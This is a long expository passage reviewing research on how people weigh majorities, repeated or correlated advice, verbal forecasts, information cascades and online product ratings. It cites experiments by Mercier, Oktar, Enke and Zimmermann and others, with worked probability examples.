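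The share matters when the judge doesn't know how competent the voters are. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) point out in *How wise is the crowd* that in a large group the majority's share is close to the average voter's chance of being right. If 75 of 100 people agree, the voters are probably right about 75% of the time on such questions, so each vote is stronger evidence than one from a voter who is right 60% of the time. A vote of 110 to 100 suggests that the voters are hardly better than chance, so its margin of 10 is weaker evidence than the same margin among more competent voters. The last column of the table assumes that all the voters have the same competence, which is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%.

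| Vote | Majority's share | Margin | Chance the majority is right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Chance the majority is right, if competence is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 2 | 69% | 81% |
| 15 to 5 | 75% | 10 | 98% | 99% |
| 75 to 25 | 75% | 50 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 110 to 100 | 52% | 10 | 98% | 75% |

Under either assumption, 75 votes out of 100 are far stronger evidence than three out of four.

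These calculations require voters who do better than chance. In *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, Oktar and Lombrozo imagine someone who believes in climate change and reads that 87% of a group denies it. If she thinks the group is wrong more often than right, the vote should make her more confident in her own belief. Votes also don't include reasons. Learning that half your friends disagree with you about a sum may make you check your arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why either answer is right. The judge therefore has to rely on her opinion of the voters.

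With more than two options, even voters who are usually wrong can be useful. If people choose the right answer out of five 40% of the time and each wrong answer 15% of the time, each extra vote that one answer has over another multiplies the odds that it, rather than the other, is right by 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7.

### Whether people follow larger majorities

*Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019) reviews experiments on how people use majority opinion. It focuses on studies in which people answered privately, because someone who answers in public may agree with a group only to fit in.

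The most robust result on group size comes from Rod Bond's 2005 meta-analysis. In the experiments he pooled, participants made a difficult perceptual judgement, saw answers that the experimenter attributed to other people, and replied in private. The more people gave an answer, the more likely participants were to adopt it. This held both across studies and within studies that varied group size.

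Morgan and colleagues (2012) varied the share of other people who agreed from 50% to 100% in several tasks with correct answers. Participants were more likely to adopt the majority's answer when that share was larger.

Young children also respond to how many people disagree with them. In a 2015 study, 3- and 4-year-olds looked at ambiguous objects and were more likely to change their minds about what they saw when three people disagreed than when one did. Sensitivity to the proportion of people who agree seems to develop later. When children judged which of two sets had more dots, 6- and 7-year-olds clearly followed larger majorities more, but younger children did not.

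Some experiments found no effect of the number of people, and Mercier and Morin explain each result differently. In one, people could see others doing something unusual and decide whether to join in. There was no correct answer, so participants were probably trying to fit in, which depends more on whether everyone agrees than on how many people there are. In another, the task was so hard that most participants adopted even a single person's answer, so three people could have little more influence. In a simulated foraging task, participants ignored other people's answers, so the number could make no difference. These explanations are plausible, but Mercier and Morin proposed them after seeing the results, and only new experiments could confirm them.

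Mercier and Morin also suggest a more general reason for the mixed results. People have always been able to watch others give their opinions, but written statistics such as "75% of subjects chose X" are a recent invention. Mercier and Morin therefore expect people to handle majorities well when they see individual opinions and less well when they read numbers. The advice experiments support this only in part. Fernandez-Duque's participants responded weakly when they read that an average came from three people, but Yaniv and Milyavsky's participants also responded weakly, even though they saw each opinion separately.

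### The shape of the response

Researchers also disagree about how people respond to the size of a majority. If 70% of a group chooses one of two options, someone who responds in proportion would choose it 70% of the time. Researchers on cultural evolution, including Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, have argued that people follow majorities more than proportionately, perhaps 85% of the time in this case. A graph of their choices against the majority's share would be S-shaped. Social psychologists such as Bibb Latané, Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas have argued that minorities have more than proportionate influence, so people might follow the 70% majority only 60% of the time, and the graph would be an inverted S.

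Mercier and Morin conclude that neither side has decisive evidence and that a simpler relation could fit as well. Studies of American jury trials favour the second view, since minorities on juries have more influence than their share of the votes. But jurors talk to one another and must reach a verdict, so these trials are not comparable with controlled experiments.

The best response to a majority depends on the number of voters and their competence. If ten people are each right 60% of the time, a majority of six is right 69% of the time, a majority of seven 84% and a majority of eight 92%. These probabilities rise faster than the majority's share of the vote, and they would rise much faster still in a group of 100. A person with no opinion of her own who only wants to be right should side with any majority of such voters, however narrow. An S-shaped response is therefore not in itself a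 sign of excessive conformity, and there is no reason to expect the same curve in studies with different groups and tasks.

### Judging a statement from the votes alone

Whether people join a majority also depends on what they already think. Kerem Oktar, Tania Lombrozo and Thomas Griffiths (2024) ran three online experiments with 886 people living in the United States, who imagined a game show in which a jury drawn at random from the audience votes on whether a statement is true. The first two experiments removed the influence of existing opinions by hiding the statement. Participants might learn only that 12 jurors had voted "true" and 17 "false", and then rate from 0 to 100 how likely the statement was to be true.

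The researchers compared these ratings with three rules. The first, which they call Bayesian, is

probability that the statement is true = (yes votes + 1)/(votes + 2)

The formula follows if the unknown probability that the statement is true is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each juror says "true" with exactly that probability. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived it in 1774.

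The second rule multiplies the opinions together, so it depends on the margin. It predicts the same rating for 15 votes to 5 as for 110 to 100. The third rule estimates the jurors' reliability from the vote and uses that estimate to judge the statement, much as in the last column of the table above.

The first experiment used 18 votes, from juries of 8 to 98 people, on which the rules disagreed strongly. Six of these votes went against the statement by a margin of ten, ranging from 1 for and 11 against to 11 for and 21 against. The margin rule gives all six the same rating, whereas the Bayesian rule gives 14% for the smallest of these juries and 35% for the largest. The 133 participants' average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the Bayesian rule, −0.08 with the margin rule and 0.79 with the reliability rule. The difference between 0.92 and 0.79 could be due to chance, but the Bayesian rule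 was also the best match for about three quarters of participants individually.

A weakness of the margin rule in this comparison was that it needs a figure for how often a single juror is right. The researchers used the value that fitted the data best, about 51%, which is barely better than a coin toss. If jurors were right 60% of the time, the rule would have given ratings near 0 or 100 for most of the larger margins, but participants' average ratings were much more moderate.

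In the second experiment, 458 people each rated 20 of 225 possible votes, from 1 to 1 up to 29 to 29. All three rules correlated with the average ratings at 0.96 or more, because they give similar predictions for most ordinary votes, but the Bayesian rule again predicted the ratings best. Combining the rules predicted the ratings better still, partly because about a quarter of participants gave ratings closer to one of the other two rules.

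The third experiment used real trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. The 295 participants first rated each statement from their own knowledge, then saw a jury's vote and rated it again. A version of the Bayesian rule that started from each person's own belief predicted the second ratings best overall, but it was now the best match for fewer than half of the participants.

A later reanalysis, *A Comment on "Learning from Aggregated Opinion"*, reproduced the published results almost perfectly. It also found that the best-fitting rule in the third experiment depends on how error is measured. The Bayesian rule had the lowest squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, and the margin rule had the lowest average absolute error. It is therefore safer to conclude that people's ratings usually stay close to the jury's share than that they follow one exact formula.

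### Sound inference or neglect of number

Under the Bayesian rule, the number of voters matters much less than it would if they were independent and competent. The rule gives a probability of 4/6 = 0.67 for three votes out of four and 76/102 = 0.75 for 75 out of 100, a rise of eight percentage points. If each voter were independently right 60% of the time, the probability would rise from 0.69 to nearly 1.

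The formula adds one yes vote and one no vote to the actual count. These extra votes have a large effect in a small jury, but it shrinks to almost nothing as the jury grows. A single yes vote gives 67%, four out of four give 83% and a hundred out of a hundred give 99%. When a jury is divided, a larger jury with the same split only brings the result closer to the share who voted yes, so 750 yes votes out of 1,000 still give 75%.

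This reasoning would be correct in a world where some questions mislead most people. Suppose that, of the statements believed by 75% of the public, exactly 75% are true, and likewise for every other percentage. A larger jury would then give a better estimate of what the public believes, but a judge who knew that exactly 75% of the public believed a statement would still be only 75% sure it was true. If all percentages were equally common, the formula would be exactly right. The average person would then be right two thirds of the time, and the correctness of any two people's answers would correlate at 0.25. A majority of the entire public would be right on only 75% of questions, because most people would be wrong on the rest.

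People may sometimes share misconceptions about trivia. One false statement in the third experiment was that the battleship Bismarck sank in the First World War, and many people who had never met could make that mistake. The researchers told participants in that experiment that the jurors had deliberated independently, but this doesn't rule out shared misconceptions.

Participants may not have reasoned about misconceptions at all, because someone who sees 75 yes votes out of 100 and answers "75%" would give almost the same ratings. Oktar and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's good fit does not show that people use Bayesian reasoning, and that the formula amounts to a simple way of combining the share of yes votes with a prior belief.

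The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people took account of the jury's size. For 12 yes votes out of 29, the formula gives 41.9% and the plain share is 41.4%, and the researchers found the two hard to separate in the first two experiments. In the third, the plain share predicted ratings far worse than the formula did, but it also left out everything participants already believed about the trivia. This result shows that people used their own knowledge, but it doesn't show that they considered the jury's size.

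The most the results establish about group size is therefore that people do not treat a large divided jury as much stronger evidence than a small one with the same split. This resembles Griffin and Tversky's finding that people pay too little attention to sample size. Whether it is a mistake depends on what people assumed about the jurors, which the experiments did not measure.

### What people believe about majority voting

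An experimenter can remove that uncertainty by stating how competent the voters are. Mercier, Dockendorff and colleagues (2020) did this in *Intuitions about the epistemic virtues of majority voting*, which reports four experiments in the United States and Japan. Participants read about an assembly voting between two options, one of which was better. In the first two experiments, they received specific figures and vastly underestimated how likely the majority was to choose the better option. Participants in a third experiment, who received less specific information, also underestimated this likelihood.

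Mercier and colleagues suggest that people estimate how often a majority is right in one of two simple ways. Some may assume that a majority is about as reliable as a single voter, and others may answer with the smallest share of voters that makes a majority. For an assembly of 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the first method gives 60% and the second about 51%. The correct answer is about 98%.

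Oktar's participants may have done something similar. In both studies, the answers were close to a percentage that participants could find in the problem or easily derive from it, such as one voter's competence or the jury's share. They would have had to calculate the majority's reliability, which rises with the number of voters even when those percentages stay the same.

In the fourth experiment, participants compared majority rule with supermajority rules, which require a larger share, such as two thirds, to approve a change. Most failed to see that supermajority rules are relatively weak at finding the better option. If the change is the better option, 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time will approve it about 98% of the time under majority rule, but only about 8% of the time under a two-thirds rule. People may be misled because a two-thirds majority, when it occurs, is better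 evidence than a narrow one.

People infer from agreement that answers are accurate and that the people giving them are competent. Pfänder and colleagues found this in six experiments with 1,197 people in the United Kingdom, even though participants had no information about how hard a question was or how competent the people answering it were. Their simulations support this inference when answers are independent and unbiased, though agreement is a much better sign of accuracy than of competence. The experiments varied how closely people agreed, so they show that people use the share who agree but are weaker evidence on whether they use the number of people.

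### A crowd of 20 and a crowd of 200

In Yonah and Kessler's dot-motion study, 66% of people chose to watch the dots rather than see a crowd's answers when the crowd had 20 members, and 52.5% did when it had 200. Chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. If crowd members were as accurate as these participants, the majority answer would be right more than 90% of the time in a crowd of 20 and about 99.99% of the time in a crowd of 200.

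Yonah and Kessler call the greater reliance on the larger crowd a bias because both crowds are far more accurate than one person, so the size of the crowd should not affect the choice. The increase in reliance suggests that some people care how many people are in the crowd. It also suggests that they underestimated the smaller crowd, since nobody who knew how accurate 20 people were would need 200 to be convinced.

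So many people may have turned the crowd down because they read the share as a probability. In the practice rounds, about two thirds of the crowd typically agreed. Someone who took that to mean the majority was about 67% likely to be right would prefer her own judgment if she felt more than 67% sure. This fits the first experiment, where confidence in practice averaged 72% among people who chose to watch and 55% among the others. But participants were not asked how reliable the majority was, and this explanation does not predict that a crowd of 200 would be more popular.

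When Yonah and Kessler made the practice dots move entirely at random, participants' answers agreed with the crowd's only about half the time, and the share who chose to watch in the final round fell to 45%. Their confidence was not reliably lower than in the first experiment, so repeatedly disagreeing with the crowd seems to have affected their choice in some way other than by lowering their confidence.

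The preference for watching the dots reduced accuracy. Across the four experiments in which participants made a final judgement themselves, 78% of those who watched the dots were right, compared with 96% of those who saw the crowd's answers.

### Two forecasts of 60%

Advisers can also give probabilities, for example when two analysts each say that a stock has a 60% chance of rising. If both worked from the same evidence, the second forecast adds little, and the average of 60% is reasonable. If each had separate evidence, both pieces point the same way, so the judge should be more confident than either analyst. The calculation is the same as for votes. If the odds start even, each forecast multiplies them by 1.5, which gives 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

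| Both advisers say | Same evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |

Five forecasts of 60%, each based on separate evidence, would justify a forecast of 88% if the event had an even chance before anyone studied it. But if the event is a stock rising, and similar stocks rise 60% of the time anyway, a forecast of 60% adds no information, and the judge should stay at 60% however many analysts repeat it.

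In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig report eight experiments, with 7,334 participants, on how people combine probability forecasts from several advisers. When advisers gave numbers, people usually averaged them. When advisers used words, people were more likely to "count" the forecasts, ending up closer to certainty than any single adviser. For example, when two advisers both called an event "likely", participants would call it "very likely".

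*Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) gives an example in which two advisers forecast whether a stock would go up. When both put the chance at 60% to 69%, most people concluded that it was 60% to 69%. When both said "rather likely", many people thought that a rise was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Similarly, two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved people toward "quite unlikely".

The number of advisers affected people's judgements more when the advice was in words than when it was in numbers, although the format does not change how much information an adviser has. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that participants probably did not think a second verbal forecast contained more new information than a second number. Mislavsky and Gaertig found no strong evidence for several other explanations they tested. According to the American Council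 on Science and Health's *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?*, additional data suggested that the effect grew until there were about five advisers and then levelled off. This is a second-hand account of a finding from outside the main experiments, so it is weak evidence about larger groups.

One explanation is that "likely" draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, and "unlikely" to the possibility that it won't, so hearing the same word twice reinforces the message. Another is that people know how to average two numbers but have no similar method for combining two phrases. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, reasoned that people who receive numbers might average them out of habit, even when they sense that the second forecast adds something. They expected people to pay more attention to whether advisers had separate evidence when the forecasts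 were in words.

They tested this with an imaginary tennis tournament. Doubles partners were paired at random, so one player's skill was unrelated to the other's. Two scouts then forecast the team's chances. Either each scout had watched a different player, or both had watched both players. In the first study, 241 people estimated the team's chances after hearing one scout and again after hearing the second, whose forecast always matched the first.

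People became more confident when the scouts had watched different players. They also gave more extreme estimates when the forecasts were in words, as Mislavsky and Gaertig had found. But contrary to the researchers' expectation, whether the evidence was separate or shared mattered about as much with numbers as with words. People who receive percentages can therefore give estimates more extreme than the average forecast when the reason for doing so is obvious. In most earlier studies the reason was not obvious, because people had to infer how much the advisers' information overlapped from the advisers' records or from a correlation.

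## Advisers who share their information

Suppose five people tell you that the stranger in the photograph is 34. If each of them guessed alone, their average should get a weight of 0.83. If four of them are repeating what the fifth told them, you have heard one guess, which should get a weight of 0.5. By the formula for correlated errors, the weight for groups that share some of their information should be in between. The number of advisers can therefore mislead a judge who doesn't know where their opinions came from.

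A repeated opinion can still be informative. Mercier and Morin imagine two friends, Lana and Patricia, who both say that an acquaintance is rude. If Patricia believes it only because Lana told her, her opinion adds little, but it suggests that she has reasons to trust Lana on such matters. It is therefore hard to say exactly how much people should discount repeated opinions.

### Correlations that people overlook

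In several studies that Mercier and Morin review, participants could learn that advisers' opinions were correlated, but not what caused the correlation. Maines told some participants in a 1990 study that the errors of every pair of forecasters correlated at about 0.8. At that level, a hundred forecasters provide about as much information as 1.25 independent ones. In a later study, Maines showed participants lists of earlier forecasts that were either highly correlated or largely unrelated. Budescu and Yu (2007) varied how much the advisers' information overlapped, and participants could infer the overlap only from the pattern of the advisers' opinions. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) told participants that some advisers had been chosen because they were likely to agree with one another.

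In all of these studies, participants failed to take the correlations into account. Pfänder and colleagues cite the last two among the studies in which people trusted advisers more, or felt more confident, when the advisers agreed more closely. Advisers who share information also tend to agree, so someone who trusts agreement and ignores its cause will trust them more than independent advisers, even though they deserve less trust.

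These tests are demanding, however. A correlation of 0.8 means little to most people, and few would work out from a set of estimates that the advisers had seen the same evidence. People might do better when they can see the shared source.

### Several articles that cite one expert

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, let participants see when articles shared a source. They gave participants invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four articles that said it would, each citing a different expert, and one that said it would not. A second group read the same mix, but all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

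The researchers repeated the experiment with other materials, using 240 new participants each time. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than those of people who had read one article on each side. Someone who considered only the number of experts would show no rise in the last column.

| Materials | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
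| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| News about Japan, with participants naming the sources before rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| Local news about a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

In the first three experiments, one expert cited four times was almost as persuasive as four experts. Participants had noticed the sources, since they could pick the names out of a list. They might have assumed that four journalists would rely on the same expert only if that expert was very good. This assumption was less likely with the student essays, because students could not have checked the claims, but the result was the same.

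In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if each cited a different source or if all cited the same one. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the same source. Even those who chose different sources then gave ratings 14 points higher after reading four articles that cited one source, compared with 20 points higher after four articles that cited four sources. This resembles the gap between what people say about larger groups and how they use advice. But the comparison involved only 79 people, and the published statistics are compatible with a true difference between the two increases of up to about 15 points, so these people may have discounted the repeated source substantially.

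In the bear story, by contrast, all the articles relied on one student who said there was a bear. Participants gave the repetition little weight because it was obvious that only one person had seen anything. Repeated articles about the economy were harder to judge, since their writers might have added their own judgment.

Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, suspected that four articles were too few for people to notice the repetition. They showed 132 people invented social media posts about genetically modified crops. After one post on each side, participants saw nine more in favour, three at a time. For one group these posts cited different experts, and for the other they all cited the same expert. The first three of the nine raised confidence about equally in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising in the group that saw different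 experts and levelled off in the other. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave similar results.

The researchers excluded people who misremembered which experts they had seen, so the results describe people who had noticed the repetition. Connor Desai and colleagues also cite a study in which only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent sources. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* reports that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions.

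### Counting the same computer twice

People may find a shared source persuasive because they think it must be good. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, avoided this problem by using computers as advisers. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, unbiased estimate, and participants knew that all four were equally good.

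One group saw the four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. In one task, the true number was 10 and the computers estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0.

| | Messages that participants saw | Average of the messages | Best estimate | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 12, 9, 10, 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 8 |
| Estimates that share computer A | 12, 10.5, 11, 6 | 9.88 | 7.75 | 9.1 |

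Both lists contain the same information. Someone who knows that A said 12 and that the average of A and B is 10.5 can work out that B said 9. But someone who simply averages the second list gives A a weight of five eighths instead of a quarter. Over many tasks, this is only as accurate as averaging 2.3 independent computers, although the participant has information from four. (In this task it happened to come closer to the truth, because D's estimate was so far off.)

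The two groups' answers differed reliably in nine of the ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for correcting the overlap completely, to 1, for averaging the messages without correction. In their appendix, the median score is 0.68 for people with overlapping messages and 0.05 for the others. Most people corrected the overlap either almost fully or hardly at all. People with overlapping messages earned about €2.70 less than the others, a gap of nearly half what participants typically earned for accuracy. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the error.

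People seem to overlook the overlap when there is more to keep track of, and the arithmetic was not the main difficulty. The average score fell by about 0.25 when the same participants alternated between separate and overlapping estimates, which drew their attention to the difference. The error disappeared with only two computers and two messages, although participants could then get the right answer by copying one of the messages. It returned when the researchers added messages based on the same two computers.

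Participants who saw four separate estimates weighted them about equally. People can therefore combine several opinions well when they have no estimate of their own to defend and the opinions are clearly independent.

### Cases in which people notice the shared source

People often give less weight to repeated evidence when the scenario is simple. In *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum, 2018), participants had some evidence of their own and learned the opinions of three other people. They were more likely to side with the three against their own evidence when each of the three had seen a separate piece of evidence than when all three had seen the same piece. They still gave the shared evidence more credit than it deserved.

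Hu and colleagues (2015) tested 4-year-olds and adults with two groups of people who contradicted each other. Everyone in one group had seen the relevant facts. In the other group, one person had seen them and told the second, who told the third, and so on. When the groups were the same size, both children and adults tended to believe the group in which everyone had seen the facts. When that group had four people and the chain had six, only the adults still did. The children apparently understood that hearsay is weaker, but two extra people were enough to outweigh that weakness.

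Mercier and Miton (2019) found that adults discounted agreement among people who had all heard something from the same person or had all witnessed the same event. They also discounted praise for a restaurant from several friends of its owner. In an experiment by Conway and Schaller (2005), participants played an executive whose colleagues all preferred the same purchase. Participants were less inclined to follow these colleagues if the boss had ordered the colleagues to choose it. Harkins and Petty (1987) found that arguments from three students were more persuasive than one student's if the three had worked separately, but not if they had worked as a committee.

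### Natural and unnatural cues

Mercier and Morin explain these successes and failures, like the mixed results on majorities, by whether the clue is ancient or recently invented. Humans have always needed to know whether someone saw something or only heard about it, and many languages have grammatical forms that require speakers to indicate how they know what they are saying. A correlation coefficient is a less natural clue that people have to learn to use. Financial experts, for example, seem able to allow for dependence among forecasts.

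This explanation fits the studies of correlations and of hearsay, but some other results are hard to reconcile with it. The articles about Japan and about the bear all named their sources in writing, yet people discounted repetition only in the bear story. Mercier and Morin suggest that people took several newspapers' endorsement as a sign of expertise, but the student essays were meant to rule this out. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiments, the computers were equally unnatural with two messages and with four, but people neglected the overlap only with four.

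Children's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing who has talked to whom is a natural clue that needs no teaching. Einav asked people aged 5 and over to choose between two groups, each of which agreed on an answer. In one group, the members had seen one another's answers. Younger children preferred that group, while older children and adults preferred the other.

A simpler account that fits more of the cases is that people discount repetition when they can easily see how many separate observations there are. They can do this when only one student saw the bear or one ball supplied all the evidence. With economic forecasts or averaged estimates, people first have to work out what each adviser adds. Mercier and Morin similarly remark that clues work best when they rule out other explanations. Alister, Perfors and Ransom, in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness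 when the relevance is clear*, also conclude that independence matters to people when its relevance is clear. But researchers have yet to test this account by separately varying the number of observations and how easy they are to count.

### Information cascades

When advisers announce their opinions one after another, those opinions can depend on one another in a less obvious way. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* describes a typical game for studying this. Urn A contains one black ball and two white ones, and urn B contains two black and one white. The experimenter chooses an urn at random. Each player in turn draws a ball, looks at it privately, puts it back and announces which urn seems more likely. Later players hear these announcements but do not see the balls that earlier players drew.

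Each black ball doubles the odds on urn B, and each white ball halves them. Suppose the first two players both say "B", and that players whose evidence is evenly balanced trust their own ball. Both must then have drawn black, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of B. If the third player draws white, the odds are still 2 to 1 for B, so she should say "B" whatever she draws. The others therefore learn nothing about her ball from her announcement. The same is true of everyone after her, so a run of a hundred such announcements gives no more evidence than the first two.

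Economists call this an information cascade. In this example, it leads everyone to the wrong urn one time in five, even though the players together may have drawn enough balls to identify the right one with near certainty. Richardson, Davis and Keil (2023) note in *Agenda setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes* that each person who joins is behaving rationally, which makes it hard to see that the later opinions are useless.

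Kübler and Weizsäcker found in 2005 that real participants are much more likely to follow a long run than a short one. This is a mistake under the standard theory, which assumes that everyone joins the cascade when they should. But people often trust their own ball over the announcements, so someone who joins a run probably has some evidence for it. Suppose that players whose ball contradicts the run follow the ball half the time. Each further "B" is then 1.25 times as likely if the urn is B as if it is A. Ten announcements in a row raise the odds of urn B to about 24 to 1, a probability of 96%, compared with 80% under the standard theory. If every player had announced only what their own ball suggested, the odds would be 1,024 to 1.

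Mercier and Morin therefore think that people follow longer runs for good reason. They also cite a meta-analysis by Weizsäcker (2010) of situations where players were better off trusting their own ball than following the others. Players earned 75% of the possible rewards, and perfect play would have earned 76%. So they rarely followed the crowd when they shouldn't have, but this is weak evidence that they understood the dependence. A player who ignored everybody else would have done just as well in those situations, and players lost money in the opposite situations because they trusted their own ball too much.

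*Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (Xie and Hayes, 2022) tested this understanding more directly. According to Richardson and colleagues, participants were as willing to follow unanimous informants who had heard one another as those who had answered privately. When asked to compare the two kinds of group, 35–40% of participants argued that the private group was more informative, 35–40% argued that the public group was, and about a quarter saw no difference. The actual difference in informativeness can be small in such tasks. With the urns described above, the chance that the informants have named the right urn is 89% after three matching private answers and 80% after three matching public ones.

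Richardson and colleagues add that people are rarely independent in ordinary life, and that letting them learn from one another sometimes makes a consensus more reliable. Urn games exclude that possibility, so people who rightly trust colleagues who confer may carry the habit over to a game where it doesn't help.

### When agreement is good evidence

Pfänder and colleagues begin with Eratosthenes, who estimated the circumference of the Earth in ancient Greece. Someone who knew nothing about him or about measuring the Earth might dismiss his figure. But if other scholars independently arrived at nearly the same number, it would be reasonable to conclude that the number was about right and the scholars were competent.

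Their first experiment copied this situation. They told 200 people that players of various unnamed games had made estimates between 1,000 and 2,000, and that nobody knew how hard the games were or how good the players were. The estimates came from distributions with a standard deviation of either 20 or 150. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average confidence in their own guess was 4.6 when the estimates were close together and 3.2 when they were far apart. Participants rated the players' skill at 4.8 and 3.5, respectively.

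If the players' estimates are independent and unbiased, the average of three has a standard error of about 12 when the standard deviation is 20 and about 87 when it is 150, so the difference in confidence was reasonable. Agreement is a weaker sign of skill because an unskilled player can be right by luck.

Advisers who copy each other or share a bias can also agree closely, even when they are wrong. Pfänder and colleagues give the example of Christian theologians who agreed that the Earth was about six thousand years old. They had all worked from the same scriptures, so their agreement was not evidence that the figure was right. A judge who sees close agreement has to consider whether something other than the truth could have caused it.

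Participants asked this question in one experiment but not in another. In the third experiment, experts predicted the value of a stock. Some participants read that all the experts owned the stock and would benefit if people believed it would reach a certain value, the same value their predictions clustered around. Close agreement raised ratings of these experts' accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 1.9 points for experts with nothing to gain. Participants therefore discounted the agreement by only about half, although it was very weak evidence of accuracy.

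In the second experiment, three players either worked alone or talked at length before giving their estimates. Participants were slightly more confident when the players had talked (4.0 compared with 3.8), though the researchers had expected them to trust the players' agreement less. This may be reasonable, since discussion sometimes improves numerical estimates, but it also means a judge might not notice when talking has merely spread one person's mistake.

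### Whether low weights guard against hidden dependence

If people are bad at spotting shared sources, they might do well to respond cautiously to the number of advisers. The table shows when this caution would help in the photograph example, where one person's typical error is 8 years, assuming that the judge's own error is unrelated to the advisers' errors. The judge gives the advisers' average either the full benchmark weight or a weight capped at 0.5.

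| Advisers and weight | Error if they worked separately | Error if all repeat one guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 advisers, weight 0.75 | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 3 advisers, weight 0.50 | 4.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 100 advisers, weight 0.99 | 0.8 years | 7.9 years |
| 100 advisers, weight 0.50 | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |

With three advisers, a cautious judge loses 0.6 years of accuracy if the advisers worked independently, and a trusting judge loses about the same if they shared information. With a hundred advisers, a trusting judge could do hardly better than with no advice if they shared information, but a cautious judge loses even more if they worked independently. Caution therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks the advisers are fairly likely to have shared information.

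To justify the small rise in odds in Fernandez-Duque's experiments, participants would have had to believe there was a 57% chance that all three advisers were repeating a single guess and a 43% chance that they had worked separately. That is as hard to believe of three strangers as a correlation of 0.57 between their errors. Suspicion of copying also can't explain why people discounted a single adviser, who has nobody in the group to copy.

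An experiment could test the explanation by varying both the number of advisers and whether they share a source. Suppose three judges all give one adviser a weight of 0.33. The first allows for the possibility that advisers share a source, the second counts advisers without considering their sources, and the third gives little extra weight to larger groups for some other reason.

| Judge | Weight on three advisers who worked separately | Weight on three who repeat one guess |
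|---|---|---|
| Guards against dependence | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Counts advisers only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Responds weakly to number | 0.41 | 0.41 |

If caution about shared information explains the low weights, people should respond fully to the number of advisers when they know the advisers worked separately, and hardly at all when they know the advisers share a source. People who are unsure whether the advisers are independent would also give low weights when the experimenter says nothing about sources, and higher weights when told that the advisers are independent.

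None of the experiments described here has this full design, but their results count against caution as the main explanation. Yousif and colleagues' readers behaved much like the judge who only counts, because a repeated expert persuaded them almost as much as four experts did. Many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants counted the same computer several times. People who are wary of hidden dependence would usually take visible dependence into account.

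People also discount others' information when it must be independent of their own. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon et al. (2026) had pairs of participants draw balls from an urn, discuss what they had drawn and then guess its contents. The partners split the payment for accurate guesses, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. A partner's draws were as informative as a participant's own, but guesses responded 54% less to them, which cost participants money. The gap remained in experiments where participants watched their partner draw the balls, so neither hidden dependence nor doubt about what the partner had seen could have caused it.

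## Product ratings and opinion polls

Shopping websites usually show a product's average rating next to the number of people who rated it, and news reports usually give a poll's result with the number of people polled. People therefore often see averages and sample sizes together. When they compare two products, they also see both sample sizes at once, as in the test problems with two hospitals.

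### Star ratings and expert tests

de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared the average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products with scores from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. The products came from 120 categories, such as car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms. When one product had a higher average rating than another, the chance that it had also done better in the tests was only 57%, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). Tossing a coin would give 50%. If both kinds of score follow normal curves, 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

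Small samples are part of the problem. Suppose individual ratings of a product have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, and one product deserves 0.3 stars more than another. With 25 ratings each, the worse product will have the higher average 24% of the time. With 150 each, this will happen only 4% of the time.

Sampling error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The Fiscal Times reports that the researchers analysed 344,157 ratings, an average of about 270 per product, although a few popular products may account for many of them. They found that expensive products and premium brands had higher ratings than their test scores warranted. If price and brand sway buyers, more ratings will not correct the average. The ratings did not predict second-hand prices either.

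De Langhe and colleagues found that shoppers judging quality relied on the average rating much more than on price or the number of ratings, and trusted the average about as much whether or not it came from enough people. In an earlier experiment, the average rating affected how good people thought a product was, but the number of ratings did not.

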